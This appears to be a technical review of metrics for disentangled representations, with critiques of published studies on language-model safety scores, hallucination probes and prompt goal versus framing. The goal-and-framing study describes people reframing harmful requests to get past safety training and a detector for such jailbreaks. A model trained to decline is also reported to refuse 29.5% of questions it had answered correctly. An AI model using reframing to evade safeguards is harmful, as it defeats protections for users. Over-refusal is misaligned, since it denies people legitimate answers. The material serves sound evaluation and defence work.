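Tight classes can also help anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data, because they leave more empty space where unfamiliar inputs can stand out. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) built networks that kept the classes spread out in the first part, the encoder, and encouraged collapse in the second, the projector. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested both parts on eight other datasets.

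| Network and part | Spread within classes (lower means more collapsed) | Error of a probe on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 42% | 88% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66% | 65% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 48% | 86% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 63% | 70% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 53% | 91% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 64% | 83% |

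In all three networks, the more collapsed part was better at detecting unfamiliar images and worse at classifying new kinds of images. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, even the best detector accepted almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar images.

This seems to conflict with Frosst and colleagues' finding that mixing the classes in hidden layers made outliers easier to recognise, but the two detectors work differently. Frosst and colleagues looked at an input's neighbours in the hidden layers, where outliers had unusually few neighbours from the predicted class. Harun and colleagues used the classifier's output scores, which detect outliers better when the classes are tight just before the output. Both designs keep the classes less separated in the earlier layers and well separated near the output. Whether class separation is a good sign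 for anomaly detection therefore depends on the layer and the detector.

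## Tests that address disentanglement directly

To test disentanglement, a researcher has to examine how the same latent space represents at least two factors. This requires either inputs labeled for several factors or inputs built so that one factor changes while the others stay fixed. The researcher must also decide whether a "part" of the representation means a coordinate, a direction or a larger subspace. A part passes if it responds strongly to its own factor and hardly at all to the others.

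Most of the standard metrics come from work on artificial images. A common test set, dSprites, contains simple shapes that vary in kind, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. It includes every combination exactly once, so the factors are independent, and every label is certain.

### Metrics for single coordinates

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information I(zⱼ; vₖ) is the number of bits that coordinate zⱼ reveals about factor vₖ. For a factor with a fixed set of values, it can't exceed the factor's entropy H(vₖ). For each factor, one takes the two coordinates that reveal most about it and computes

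gapₖ = (I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)) / H(vₖ)

The MIG is the mean gap over all factors. It is 1 if, for each factor, one coordinate fully determines it and the other coordinates carry no information about it. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest mutual information because a rotation spreads each factor over several coordinates.

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores in 2018: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, or DCI. A probe predicts each factor from all the coordinates, and Rᵢⱼ measures how much coordinate i contributes to predicting factor j. With K factors, the disentanglement of coordinate i is

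Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log K, where pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Here H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the coordinate's importance across the factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance, so unused coordinates don't count. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importance across the coordinates, and is high when only one coordinate helps to predict each factor. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. Because that error depends on how powerful the probe is, *DCI-ES* (2022) adds a fourth score, explicitness, which measures how easily a probe can extract the factors.

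Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, based their interventional robustness score (IRS) on what happens when someone sets a factor from outside. For one coordinate and one factor,

IRS = 1 − (largest shift from changing the other factors) / (largest shift from changing any factor)

Each shift is a distance from the coordinate's mean. The numerator is computed with the factor of interest held fixed, then averaged over that factor's values. A coordinate's score is its highest IRS across the factors.

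The pictures from the previous section, with shape *s* and colour *c*, show how the metrics respond to a 45-degree rotation. The weights are the absolute values of the coefficients in a linear regression that predicts each factor.

| Coordinate | Bits about shape | Bits about colour | Weight for shape | Weight for colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
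| Turned, first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Turned, second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Unlike the silhouette score and linear probes, MIG and DCI disentanglement both change under the rotation. Before the rotation, the gap is 1 for every factor and each coordinate helps predict only one factor, so both scores are 1. Afterwards, the two coordinates carry equal information about each factor, and each coordinate is equally useful for predicting both factors, so both scores are 0.

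The next table adds three other representations. Its entries hold if the DCI probe is flexible enough to read any factor present and divides credit equally between equally useful coordinates.

| Representation | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*s*, *c*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, turned by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both factors in one coordinate: (*s* + 2*c*, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
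| Each factor stored twice: (*s*, *c*, *s*, *c*) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Colour lost: (*s*, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 for shape | 1 |

MIG tests whether each factor is encoded in a single coordinate, so it can be high even when one coordinate encodes several factors, as the third row shows. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this problem with simulated reaching movements. Strong regularisation gathered all the factors in a single latent variable and the MIG became large, so the paper excluded such cases. In the last row, DCI disentanglement and IRS are perfect even though the representation has lost the colour. Neither score means much without informativeness, which would show that a probe can only guess the colour.

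### What 12,600 models showed

After proving their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues tested disentanglement experimentally. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven image datasets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each, or 12,600 models in total. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent variables. The researchers then scored them with six metrics, including MIG and DCI disentanglement.

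Five of the six metrics tended to rank the models similarly. The exception was modularity, which uses mutual information to check that each coordinate depends on at most one factor. The other five agreed strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other four datasets. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed particularly well.

Disentanglement scores can conflict more sharply in small comparisons. Suter and colleagues scored five models on dSprites, and β-TCVAE came first by IRS (0.72) and last by DCI disentanglement (0.16). They attribute the low DCI score partly to the model's many inactive coordinates, which counted as much as active ones in their unweighted average, and partly to its developers' tuning, which had not counted shape as a factor. In another model, one coordinate tracked object size so well that DCI placed it in the top 18% of all coordinates. IRS placed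 it in the bottom 4%, because changing the object's position or rotation could still change its value considerably.

The random seed mattered more than the choice of method. In Locatello and colleagues' analysis, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A good run with a poor setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting. Comparisons of disentanglement scores therefore also need several runs per method.

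Good settings also transferred poorly across metrics and datasets. Locatello and colleagues chose the best setting by one metric on one dataset, then compared a model with that setting against a randomly chosen model. With the same metric and dataset but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 62.6% with a different metric, 59.3% with a different dataset and 54.9% with both.

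They also did not find a score that could identify the good models without using labels. One candidate is total correlation, which measures the statistical dependence between coordinates. Chen and colleagues had averaged over runs at each regularisation strength and found a strong link between low total correlation and high MIG. But *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) reports that while three methods trained on dSprites, total correlation fell but MIG fluctuated and sometimes declined.

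Locatello and colleagues also tested the claim that disentanglement lets a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples. They divided each model's accuracy with 100 training examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled.

### Where the metrics go wrong

Correlated factors are the most common difficulty outside artificial images. Suppose 90% of the discs are blue and 90% of the squares are red. The representation (*s*, *c*) still has one factor per coordinate, but its first coordinate now carries 0.53 bits of information about colour. Its MIG drops from 1 to 0.47, although the model has not changed.

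A metric can also give a high score to an entangled representation. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. If the factors nearly always move together, most mixtures of them correlate highly with each one. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built representations that mixed all their factors, and the MCC reached 0.97 when the factors were highly correlated.

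They propose four requirements for a metric:

- It should not depend on how strongly the factors correlate.
- It should forgive the loss of a factor that the others determine, but not the loss of an independent one.
- Extra coordinates that add no information should not change it.
- It should be near 0 for random vectors.

None of the common metrics tested meets all four requirements. The second is especially hard to meet. In an electrical circuit, for example, current and resistance determine the voltage, so a representation can leave out voltage without losing information, but none of the metrics accounted for this kind of redundancy.

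The failure on extra coordinates matters most when comparing models whose latent spaces differ in size. For one type of mixed representation, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although every version was entangled. A wider latent space could therefore score higher without being more disentangled.

A related problem is that small samples raise the MCC of random vectors. Joshi and colleagues approximate this score as √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n inputs, which gives nearly 0.3 for 4,096 coordinates and 200 inputs. They advise reporting the score of random vectors alongside that of the representation being tested. All these tests used artificial representations and continuous factors, so the exact figures may not hold for yes-or-no labels on prompts.

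When factors are correlated, the simplest remedy is to balance the test inputs so that every combination is equally common. Where that is impossible, IRS weights the observed inputs to estimate the effect of an outside change to one factor, though it still needs some examples of the rare combinations. T-MEX, a 2025 metric that Joshi and colleagues describe, tests whether a coordinate and a factor are still related after accounting for other variables. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) computes DCI importances from the joint covariance of the coordinates and factors. In the example with 90% agreement, a regression based on that covariance would still give the first coordinate a weight of 1 for shape and 0 for colour.

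Training on correlated data does not necessarily make a model much less disentangled. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) introduced correlations between one, two and three pairs of factors in artificial images. DCI scores fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 in each case. This drop was smaller than the spread between seeds on uncorrelated data (0.105).

The choice of probe can determine a DCI score. In model B from the first section, with coordinates (10*s*, *s* × *c*, *p*), a linear probe can't predict colour at all. It gives every coordinate zero weight for colour, so no coordinate appears to encode more than one factor and the disentanglement score is a perfect 1. A probe that can multiply the first two coordinates predicts colour without error. If it assigns them equal importance for colour, the score is 0.71. Published work has used linear coefficients,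 random forests and boosted trees, so a DCI score should be reported with the probe used.

MIG needs no probe, but a continuous coordinate usually has to be divided into bins before its mutual information with a factor can be estimated. If the bins are so narrow that each input has its own, every coordinate appears to determine every factor, and the MIG is 0 even for a perfect representation. The MIG is also 0 if all inputs fall into one bin. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same number of bins and inputs for both, and any difference should hold for several bin widths.

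### Changing one attribute inside a language model

Language models rarely devote one coordinate to one concept, so metrics that assess individual coordinates would give most of these models low scores. Researchers first have to find the directions or subspaces that represent the concepts. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests such a subspace by changing it inside the model and checking the model's answers.

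The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model stores a city's continent separately from its language. The researcher uses a method to find a candidate subspace for "continent", runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, and saves the part of the hidden state that lies in this subspace. As the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces the same part of the hidden state for Paris with the saved one. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. With the same replacement, a prompt about the language people speak in Paris should still produce "French".

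The benchmark computes two scores and their mean:

- Cause: how often the answer about the target attribute changes to the other entity's value.
- Iso (isolation): how often the answers about the other attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The table shows the Disentangle score for several methods on the language model Llama2-7B, tested on entities or prompt templates not used for training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by training on such replacements. The multi-task version also trains the subspace so that the replacements leave the other attributes unchanged.

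| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that changed nothing would score 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, and so 50% on Disentangle. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below that, and even the best method was far from perfect. Cause and Iso therefore need to be reported separately. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

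A low score can mean that the model entangles the attributes or that the method failed to find the right subspace. In Huang and colleagues' tests, all five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, which suggests that the model itself entangles these pairs. Continent and language could be separated. The score for isolating country also rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Comparing two models would require using the same method, subspace size and training data for both.

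### Tests for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a language model's hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs and scored them on eight measures. Three of the tests for separating concepts are a version of RAVEL and two new ones:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned to rely on, say, gender as well as profession. It sets the few features most related to gender to zero and measures how much the probe's accuracy on profession improves.
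- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each class, sets the features most relevant to one class to zero, and checks that only that class's probe gets worse.

These scores measure the SAE's features, not the hidden states those features are computed from, so they can't by themselves show that one language model is better disentangled than another.

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, did best on all three tests at the usual levels of sparsity, although they reconstructed the hidden states slightly less accurately than some rivals. Most other designs got worse at SCR as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split concepts into fragments. Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because that model represents the labelled concepts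 less clearly.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using either SCR or TPP, after testing both on 35 SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. When the tests removed ten features at a time, TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65, but 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher on it than a perfect set of features did. When the tests removed 500 features, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. On a real language model, again with 500 features removed, both scores fell during training.

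RAVEL did better. Five repeats on one SAE gave a Disentangle score of 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The Cause score varied much more, so a difference between two single-run Cause scores is reliable only if it is at least about 0.075. Chanin couldn't compare RAVEL with known features because RAVEL needs a real language model. The repeats therefore show that the Disentangle score is stable, but not that it is valid. The case for Matryoshka SAEs now depends more on RAVEL than on the two new tests.

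### When good DCI scores fail to predict control

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of two language models. DCI disentanglement was high, meaning that most features responded to only one concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach full accuracy. These results concern predicting a concept from features, which is different from controlling the concept with them.

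They then raised the feature most correlated with each concept and measured what changed using probes on the final layer. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the target by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. One common type of SAE averaged 0.29 on Pythia-70M and 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B. Each target has seven to nine unrelated values, so at a score of 0.29, each unrelated value moved, on average, a little under half as much as the target. The best type reached 0.84 on Pythia-70M but only 0.45 on Gemma-2-2B.

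Raising two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). Two features can therefore act independently of each other even when each changes several concepts.

Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest normal value, which may push the model into states it never reaches on real text. RAVEL avoids this by copying values from another real input. Still, a claim that one can change a model's tone without changing its topic needs to be tested with an intervention, because a high DCI score is evidence only about where information is stored.

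### Cheaper checks

Some useful tests need only two labels and a few linear probes. If a paper claims that one part of a representation encodes content and another encodes style, a probe can be trained to predict style from the content part. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) used this leakage test on the part of an image representation that was meant to exclude the labelled attributes. Accuracy near chance supports the claim of separation, as long as another probe can still predict content from the same part.

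Concept removal deletes the directions that a linear probe uses for colour, then trains new probes for colour and shape. In the turned square, the new colour probe can only guess and the new shape probe is still perfect, so a space can pass this test even if its directions for colour and shape don't follow the axes. A space can also pass wrongly if the linear probe couldn't read colour to begin with, as in model B, where a more flexible probe can. Reports of this test should therefore give probe accuracy both before and after removal.

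Another option is to compare the directions in which two factors move the vectors. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds a direction for each concept and scores how close it is to perpendicular to the others. For two continuous factors x and y, *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* suggests

1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

where g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of the steps the vector takes when x or y changes slightly, and g_xy is the inner product of the two steps. The score is 1 for perpendicular steps. But it never falls below 0.5, even for parallel steps, and if one of two parallel steps is ten times as long as the other, it is 0.90. The cosine of the angle would not have this problem.

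Right angles are not enough to show disentanglement either. Applying the formula to whole steps in model B gives shape and colour a score of 0.99, even though the colour direction reverses when a disc becomes a square.

Swapped-factor generalisation detects this by training a probe for colour on discs only and testing it on squares, then doing the reverse. Models A and C pass because the same rule for colour works for both shapes. Model B fails completely. For prompts, the two factors could be a request's goal and its framing. A probe for harmful goals would be trained on direct questions and tested on role-play, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in each. Passing shows that the factor has a consistent direction, but not that it has its own coordinate or that the model uses it.

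### What each test costs

| Test | Labels | Other requirements | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette or linear probe | One factor | Held-out inputs | The classes are compact and separate, or linearly readable |
| Swapped-factor probe | Two factors in all combinations | A probe for each factor | One rule reads a factor whatever the other's value |
| Leakage or removal | Two factors | Probes for both, before and after any removal | One factor can be excluded without losing the other |
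| MIG or DCI | Every factor of interest, on many inputs | Bins or a suitable probe | Factors and coordinates match |
| IRS | The same, with varied combinations | Enough examples of rare combinations | A coordinate stays stable when other factors change |
| RAVEL | Several attributes of many entities | Access to hidden states and a method for finding subspaces | One attribute of the model's answers can change alone |

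With labels for only one factor, an author can still measure how far apart the classes are and how accurately a probe predicts them. Replacing the value along the relevant direction, as in RAVEL, can even show that the direction affects the model's answers. But these tests can't show whether the same direction also encodes other factors.

A second label often takes little work to get. A prompt's length, language and source dataset need no annotation. An author can also write each request in two styles, so that the style is known with certainty. Writing 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, each as a direct question and as part of a story, gives 400 prompts that cover all four combinations, which is enough for a first swapped-factor test.

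## Checking published claims about language models

Developers usually judge a language model's safety by what it writes. In *Beyond Refusals*, Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead examine its latent space. Their Alignment Quality Index (AQI) rates a model by how well the vectors for safe and unsafe prompts separate. They treat wide separation as a sign of alignment, meaning that the model reflects human values and safety rules, and call poor separation "entanglement". They argue that a low AQI can identify a model that gives safe answers without internally distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

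### The Alignment Quality Index and its prompts

The prompt set, LITMUS, contains 10,000 one-line prompts. Half are safe and come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The rest are unsafe and come from three other collections, which cover harmful requests, material for testing content filters, and hate speech. A typical safe prompt asks for the capital of Norway, and a typical unsafe one asks for help with violence or fraud.

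The safe and unsafe prompts also differ in topic and source. Many of the safe ones are short factual questions, while the unsafe ones tend to ask for instructions, plans or insults. A model that distinguished geography from crime but did not represent safety would still separate the two groups.

Borah and colleagues acknowledge that "lexical or topical biases" could produce spurious clusters. They found that the genre of the prompts alone could change AQI by up to 0.12, which is more than the 0.07 difference between the two highest-rated training methods in their main comparison.

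An invented example shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Two models each represent a prompt's source and safety along perpendicular directions, and everything else about the prompts adds a variance of 100. Each model processes 1,000 prompts. In the confounded set, all safe prompts come from one source and all unsafe prompts from another. In the crossed set, each source supplies half the safe prompts and half the unsafe ones.

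| Model | Distance between sources | Distance between safe and unsafe | Calinski-Harabasz for safety, confounded set | For safety, crossed set | For source, crossed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 91 | 1 | 91 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 46 | 23 | 23 |

On the confounded set, model X scores twice as high as model Y, although model X doesn't represent safety at all. The crossed set shows this, because model X's index there is about 1, the value two identical groups would get.

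Another concern is that AQI's layer weights are trained to increase the separation that the score measures. AQI takes a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers, and Borah and colleagues learn the weights with a loss that pushes safe and unsafe vectors apart. About 30 weights, one per layer, are far too few to separate randomly labelled prompts as completely as the 768-dimensional example did. But the training will still give more weight to the layers where safe and unsafe prompts differ most, whether in harm or in topic.

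The layer weights are learned from LITMUS, which also supplies the prompts in the main evaluation. A stricter test would learn the weights on some sources and compute AQI on others. An appendix describes an alternative that needs no training. It weights each layer by its similarity to a reference vector, such as the average for known safe answers, so safety labels influence that result too.

### One quantity counted twice

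AQI combines two of the cluster scores defined earlier, the Calinski-Harabasz index (CH) and the Xie-Beni index (XB). The main formula is

AQI = λ / XB + (1 − λ) × CH

where λ is 0.5 by default. Borah and colleagues justify the combination by arguing that CH captures the global gap between the groups, while XB detects local overlap that CH can miss. For two classes of equal size, however, the two indices contain the same information.

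Let n be the number of prompts and g the distance between the two class centres. B and W are the between-class and within-class sums of squares, as before. Both class centres lie g/2 from the overall centre, so

B = n(g/2)² = ng²/4

With two classes, the definitions of the indices become

CH = (n − 2)B / W = n(n − 2)g² / 4W

XB = W / (ng²)

The second line gives W = ng² × XB. Putting this into the first line gives

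CH = (n − 2) / (4 × XB)

The four points used earlier to introduce the scores confirm this. Their Xie-Beni index was 1/36, so CH should be 2 × 36 / 4 = 18, which matches the earlier value. If the classes differ in size, p(1 − p) replaces the 1/4, where p is the share of prompts in one class. The two indices therefore rank models in the same order on any fixed set of prompts.

With 1,000 prompts, CH is about 250 times as large as 1/XB, so the Xie-Beni term contributes 0.4% of the sum at the default λ. Changing λ multiplies every model's AQI by the same factor, so the paper finds AQI stable for λ between 0.3 and 0.7, as expected. The paper also reports that CH alone favoured overly cautious models and XB alone favoured overconfident ones, but the standard formulas can't favour different models in this way when both are applied to the same two groups.

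The main formula doesn't normalise either index. With 1,000 prompts and an XB of 0.1, it would give an AQI of about 1,250, but the published values lie between 0 and 1. An appendix gives a normalised version:

AQI = (CH / CH_max)^λ × exp(−XB)^(1−λ)

CH_max is the 99th percentile of CH in a reference pool. This puts the values on a convenient scale but adds no information. Both factors fall as the Xie-Beni index (XB) rises, so models scored on the same prompts are still ranked by XB.

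A table on the effect of batch size seems to use the normalised version. With λ at 0.5 and CH_max at about 39, the formula reproduces all four AQI values in the table (0.76, 0.71, 0.67 and 0.65). Almost all of the change in AQI comes from CH, because the Xie-Beni factor stays at about 0.95.

The two indices in that table are inconsistent with each other, though. For a batch of 128 prompts, the listed XB of 0.097 implies a CH of about 325, but the table gives 18.2. CH should also grow with the batch, yet it falls from 24.6 to 18.2 as the batch grows from 16 to 128. Elsewhere, the same appendix uses the name Xie-Beni for a different formula, based on the closest pair of safe and unsafe points. This difference may explain part of the mismatch.

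A separate table gives AQI for seven human values, such as justice and empathy. In every row, AQI is higher than both of its listed components, which is impossible for a weighted average of the two. Readers would need the raw indices and the code to know what an AQI value measures.

### Agreement with behavioural judges

Borah and colleagues correlated AQI with two measures of behaviour. The first, G-Eval, uses GPT-4 to grade answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The second uses another language model to judge answers by similar criteria. All the tested models derive from Llama-2-Chat 7B.

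| Training or test | AQI | G-Eval | Judge | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Direct preference optimisation, adversarial prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

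All three measures rank the rows in the same order, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The last row tests the top row's model on harder prompts, so there are only three models. A score unrelated to behaviour would match the judges' ordering of three models one time in six. AQI also scores groups of prompts rather than single prompts, so the correlation within a row depends on how the prompts were grouped.

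In other experiments, AQI and the judges' scores diverge. When harmful requests were reworded to look innocent, G-Eval rose from 0.32 to 0.81, while AQI rose only from 0.34 to 0.42. After one model received further training on ordinary conversations, G-Eval stayed level and AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68. In both cases, the paper concludes that AQI had detected a hidden problem. But if agreement with the judges validates AQI and disagreement shows that it detects problems they miss, neither result can count against it. A better test would be whether models comply with more harmful requests after their AQI falls.

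The paper comes closest to such a test with eight models of 1.1 to 65 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on noisy data, AQI fell by 73% in the smallest model, where attacks succeeded 90% of the time, and by 20% in the largest, where they succeeded 43% of the time. Both the drop in AQI and the attack success rate change with model size, so size could explain the link between them.

Borah and colleagues also present AQI's stability as an advantage. As the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, rose from 0.2 to 1.0, G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42 and AQI only from 0.84 to 0.81. But a model's vectors for a prompt don't depend on temperature, and neither does the prompt's length, so this kind of stability doesn't show that a score measures alignment.

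The small change in AQI suggests that the vectors also encode the sampled answers, as the paper's notation implies. If so, the wording of refusals could itself separate the classes, since a model typically answers exam questions and declines harmful requests with an apology.

The paper lists many limitations, including that an AQI of 0.70 may not mean the same thing in different model families, that a single outlier can distort the score, and that a division into safe and unsafe ignores degrees of harm. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that these models represent exam questions differently from harmful requests and that the size of the difference varies with training and wording. It does not show that safety is disentangled from topic. A model could also represent harm clearly and still comply with a harmful request.

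### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the common belief that a model's hidden states reveal when it is hallucinating. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth.

To divide the false answers into two kinds, they then blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the false answer an associated hallucination. For example, a model might name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it strongly links him with that city. They called the other false answers, which depended less on the name, unassociated hallucinations.

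The table compares each kind of false answer with the correct answers. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| False answers | Model | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | Llama-3-8B | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unassociated | Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
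| Associated | Llama-3-8B | 0.002 | 14.2 | 0.69 |
| Associated | Mistral-7B | −0.001 | 25.3 | 0.63 |

The t-SNE maps show the same contrast. The unassociated hallucinations form their own group, while the associated ones are mixed with the correct answers. The vectors still contain information about whether an associated answer is true, though the maps and silhouettes don't reveal it. The probes perform well above guessing, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.66 to 0.72 for Llama and 0.61 to 0.65 for Mistral.

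The signal is weak, however. At one threshold, the probe detected associated hallucinations with 60% sensitivity and 68% specificity, compared with 87% and 93% for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues consider this far from reliable enough for practical use. They used 2,000 training answers, and more data or a more flexible probe might extract a stronger signal. The maps show layer 25 while the probes use the final layer, so the columns may not describe the same vectors.

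The high silhouette scores also need careful interpretation, because some of the separation follows from how the researchers defined unassociated hallucinations. They classed a hallucination as unassociated if the person's name had little effect on the answer, then measured the vectors at the position where the model produces the answer. They point out this circularity for their attention results, and show that changing the hidden states directly gives the same pattern.

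Most unassociated hallucinations concern obscure people, so the number of Wikipedia page views can also distinguish them, without access to the model's hidden states. For Llama, page views give an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated hallucinations. For associated hallucinations the AUROC is 0.48, no better than guessing.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is using information it learned about the person, rather than whether the answer is true. Labelling answers only as true or false would have hidden this. In Llama, 84% of the false answers were unassociated (not based on such information), so a map coloured by those labels would mostly have shown the easy cases and made the hidden states appear to separate true answers from false ones.

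The difference also affected training. When the researchers trained Llama to decline questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After the same training on associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. The study covers short factual completions by two open models, so the proportions may differ for longer answers or newer systems.

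### Separating a prompt's goal from its framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) make a claim about disentanglement itself. They distinguish a prompt's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the prompt presents that goal). Someone with a harmful goal may change only the framing to get past a model's safety training, so a detector that could isolate the framing would be useful.

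Their data suit this question better than LITMUS does. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other fixed. This produced 6,269 prompts, which form more than 86,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing.

They then trained a small network, without changing the language model, to turn the model's hidden state into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. The training loss pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal, and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing. It also penalizes similarity in direction between the two vectors, and errors in rebuilding the hidden state from them.

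To test the result, Farzam and colleagues measured how strongly each factor is associated with each part. Their measure, η², is the share of a part's variance explained by the goal or framing.

| Model | Goal, in goal part | Framing, in goal part | Goal, in framing part | Framing, in framing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
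| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In all four models, each part is more strongly associated with its own factor than with the other. But in Llama-3-8B, the goal part is associated twice as strongly with the goal as with the framing, while the framing part is associated only slightly more strongly with the framing than with the goal (0.22 against 0.18).

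A t-SNE map of the framing part, coloured by framing, could still show tidy groups. It would reflect only the 0.22 and would not reveal the 0.18. Even a map of each part, coloured by its own factor, would reflect only the two favourable numbers for each model.

The 0.18 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because η² rises with the number of categories. If labels are random, its expected value is (k − 1)/(n − 1) for k categories and n prompts, which is 0.18 for, for example, 180 goals and 1,000 prompts. The cross-associations would also rise if certain goals and framings occurred together more often than chance. Repeating the calculation with shuffled goal and framing labels would show how far each number, including the favourable ones, exceeds what random labels would give.

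Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some leakage between the parts, since not every goal makes sense in every framing, and describe the parts as dominated by one factor but not fully decoupled. The table supports this claim of partial separation for the trained network's outputs. It doesn't show that the language models' own hidden states have separate parts for goal and framing. It also doesn't show that Mistral is better disentangled than Llama, because the network may have trained better on one model than on the other.

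They also built a detector that flags prompts whose framing part looks unusual compared with that of harmless prompts. The final-layer version was 82% accurate on Llama-3-8B, compared with 75% for an earlier method. This result is useful, but it isn't further evidence of disentanglement, because the framing part may also contain information about the goal that helps the detector. They argue that a detector based on framing should generalise to new goals. Because so much information about the goal may have leaked into the framing part, this claim has to be tested on goals left out of training.

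### Changing the harmless prompts

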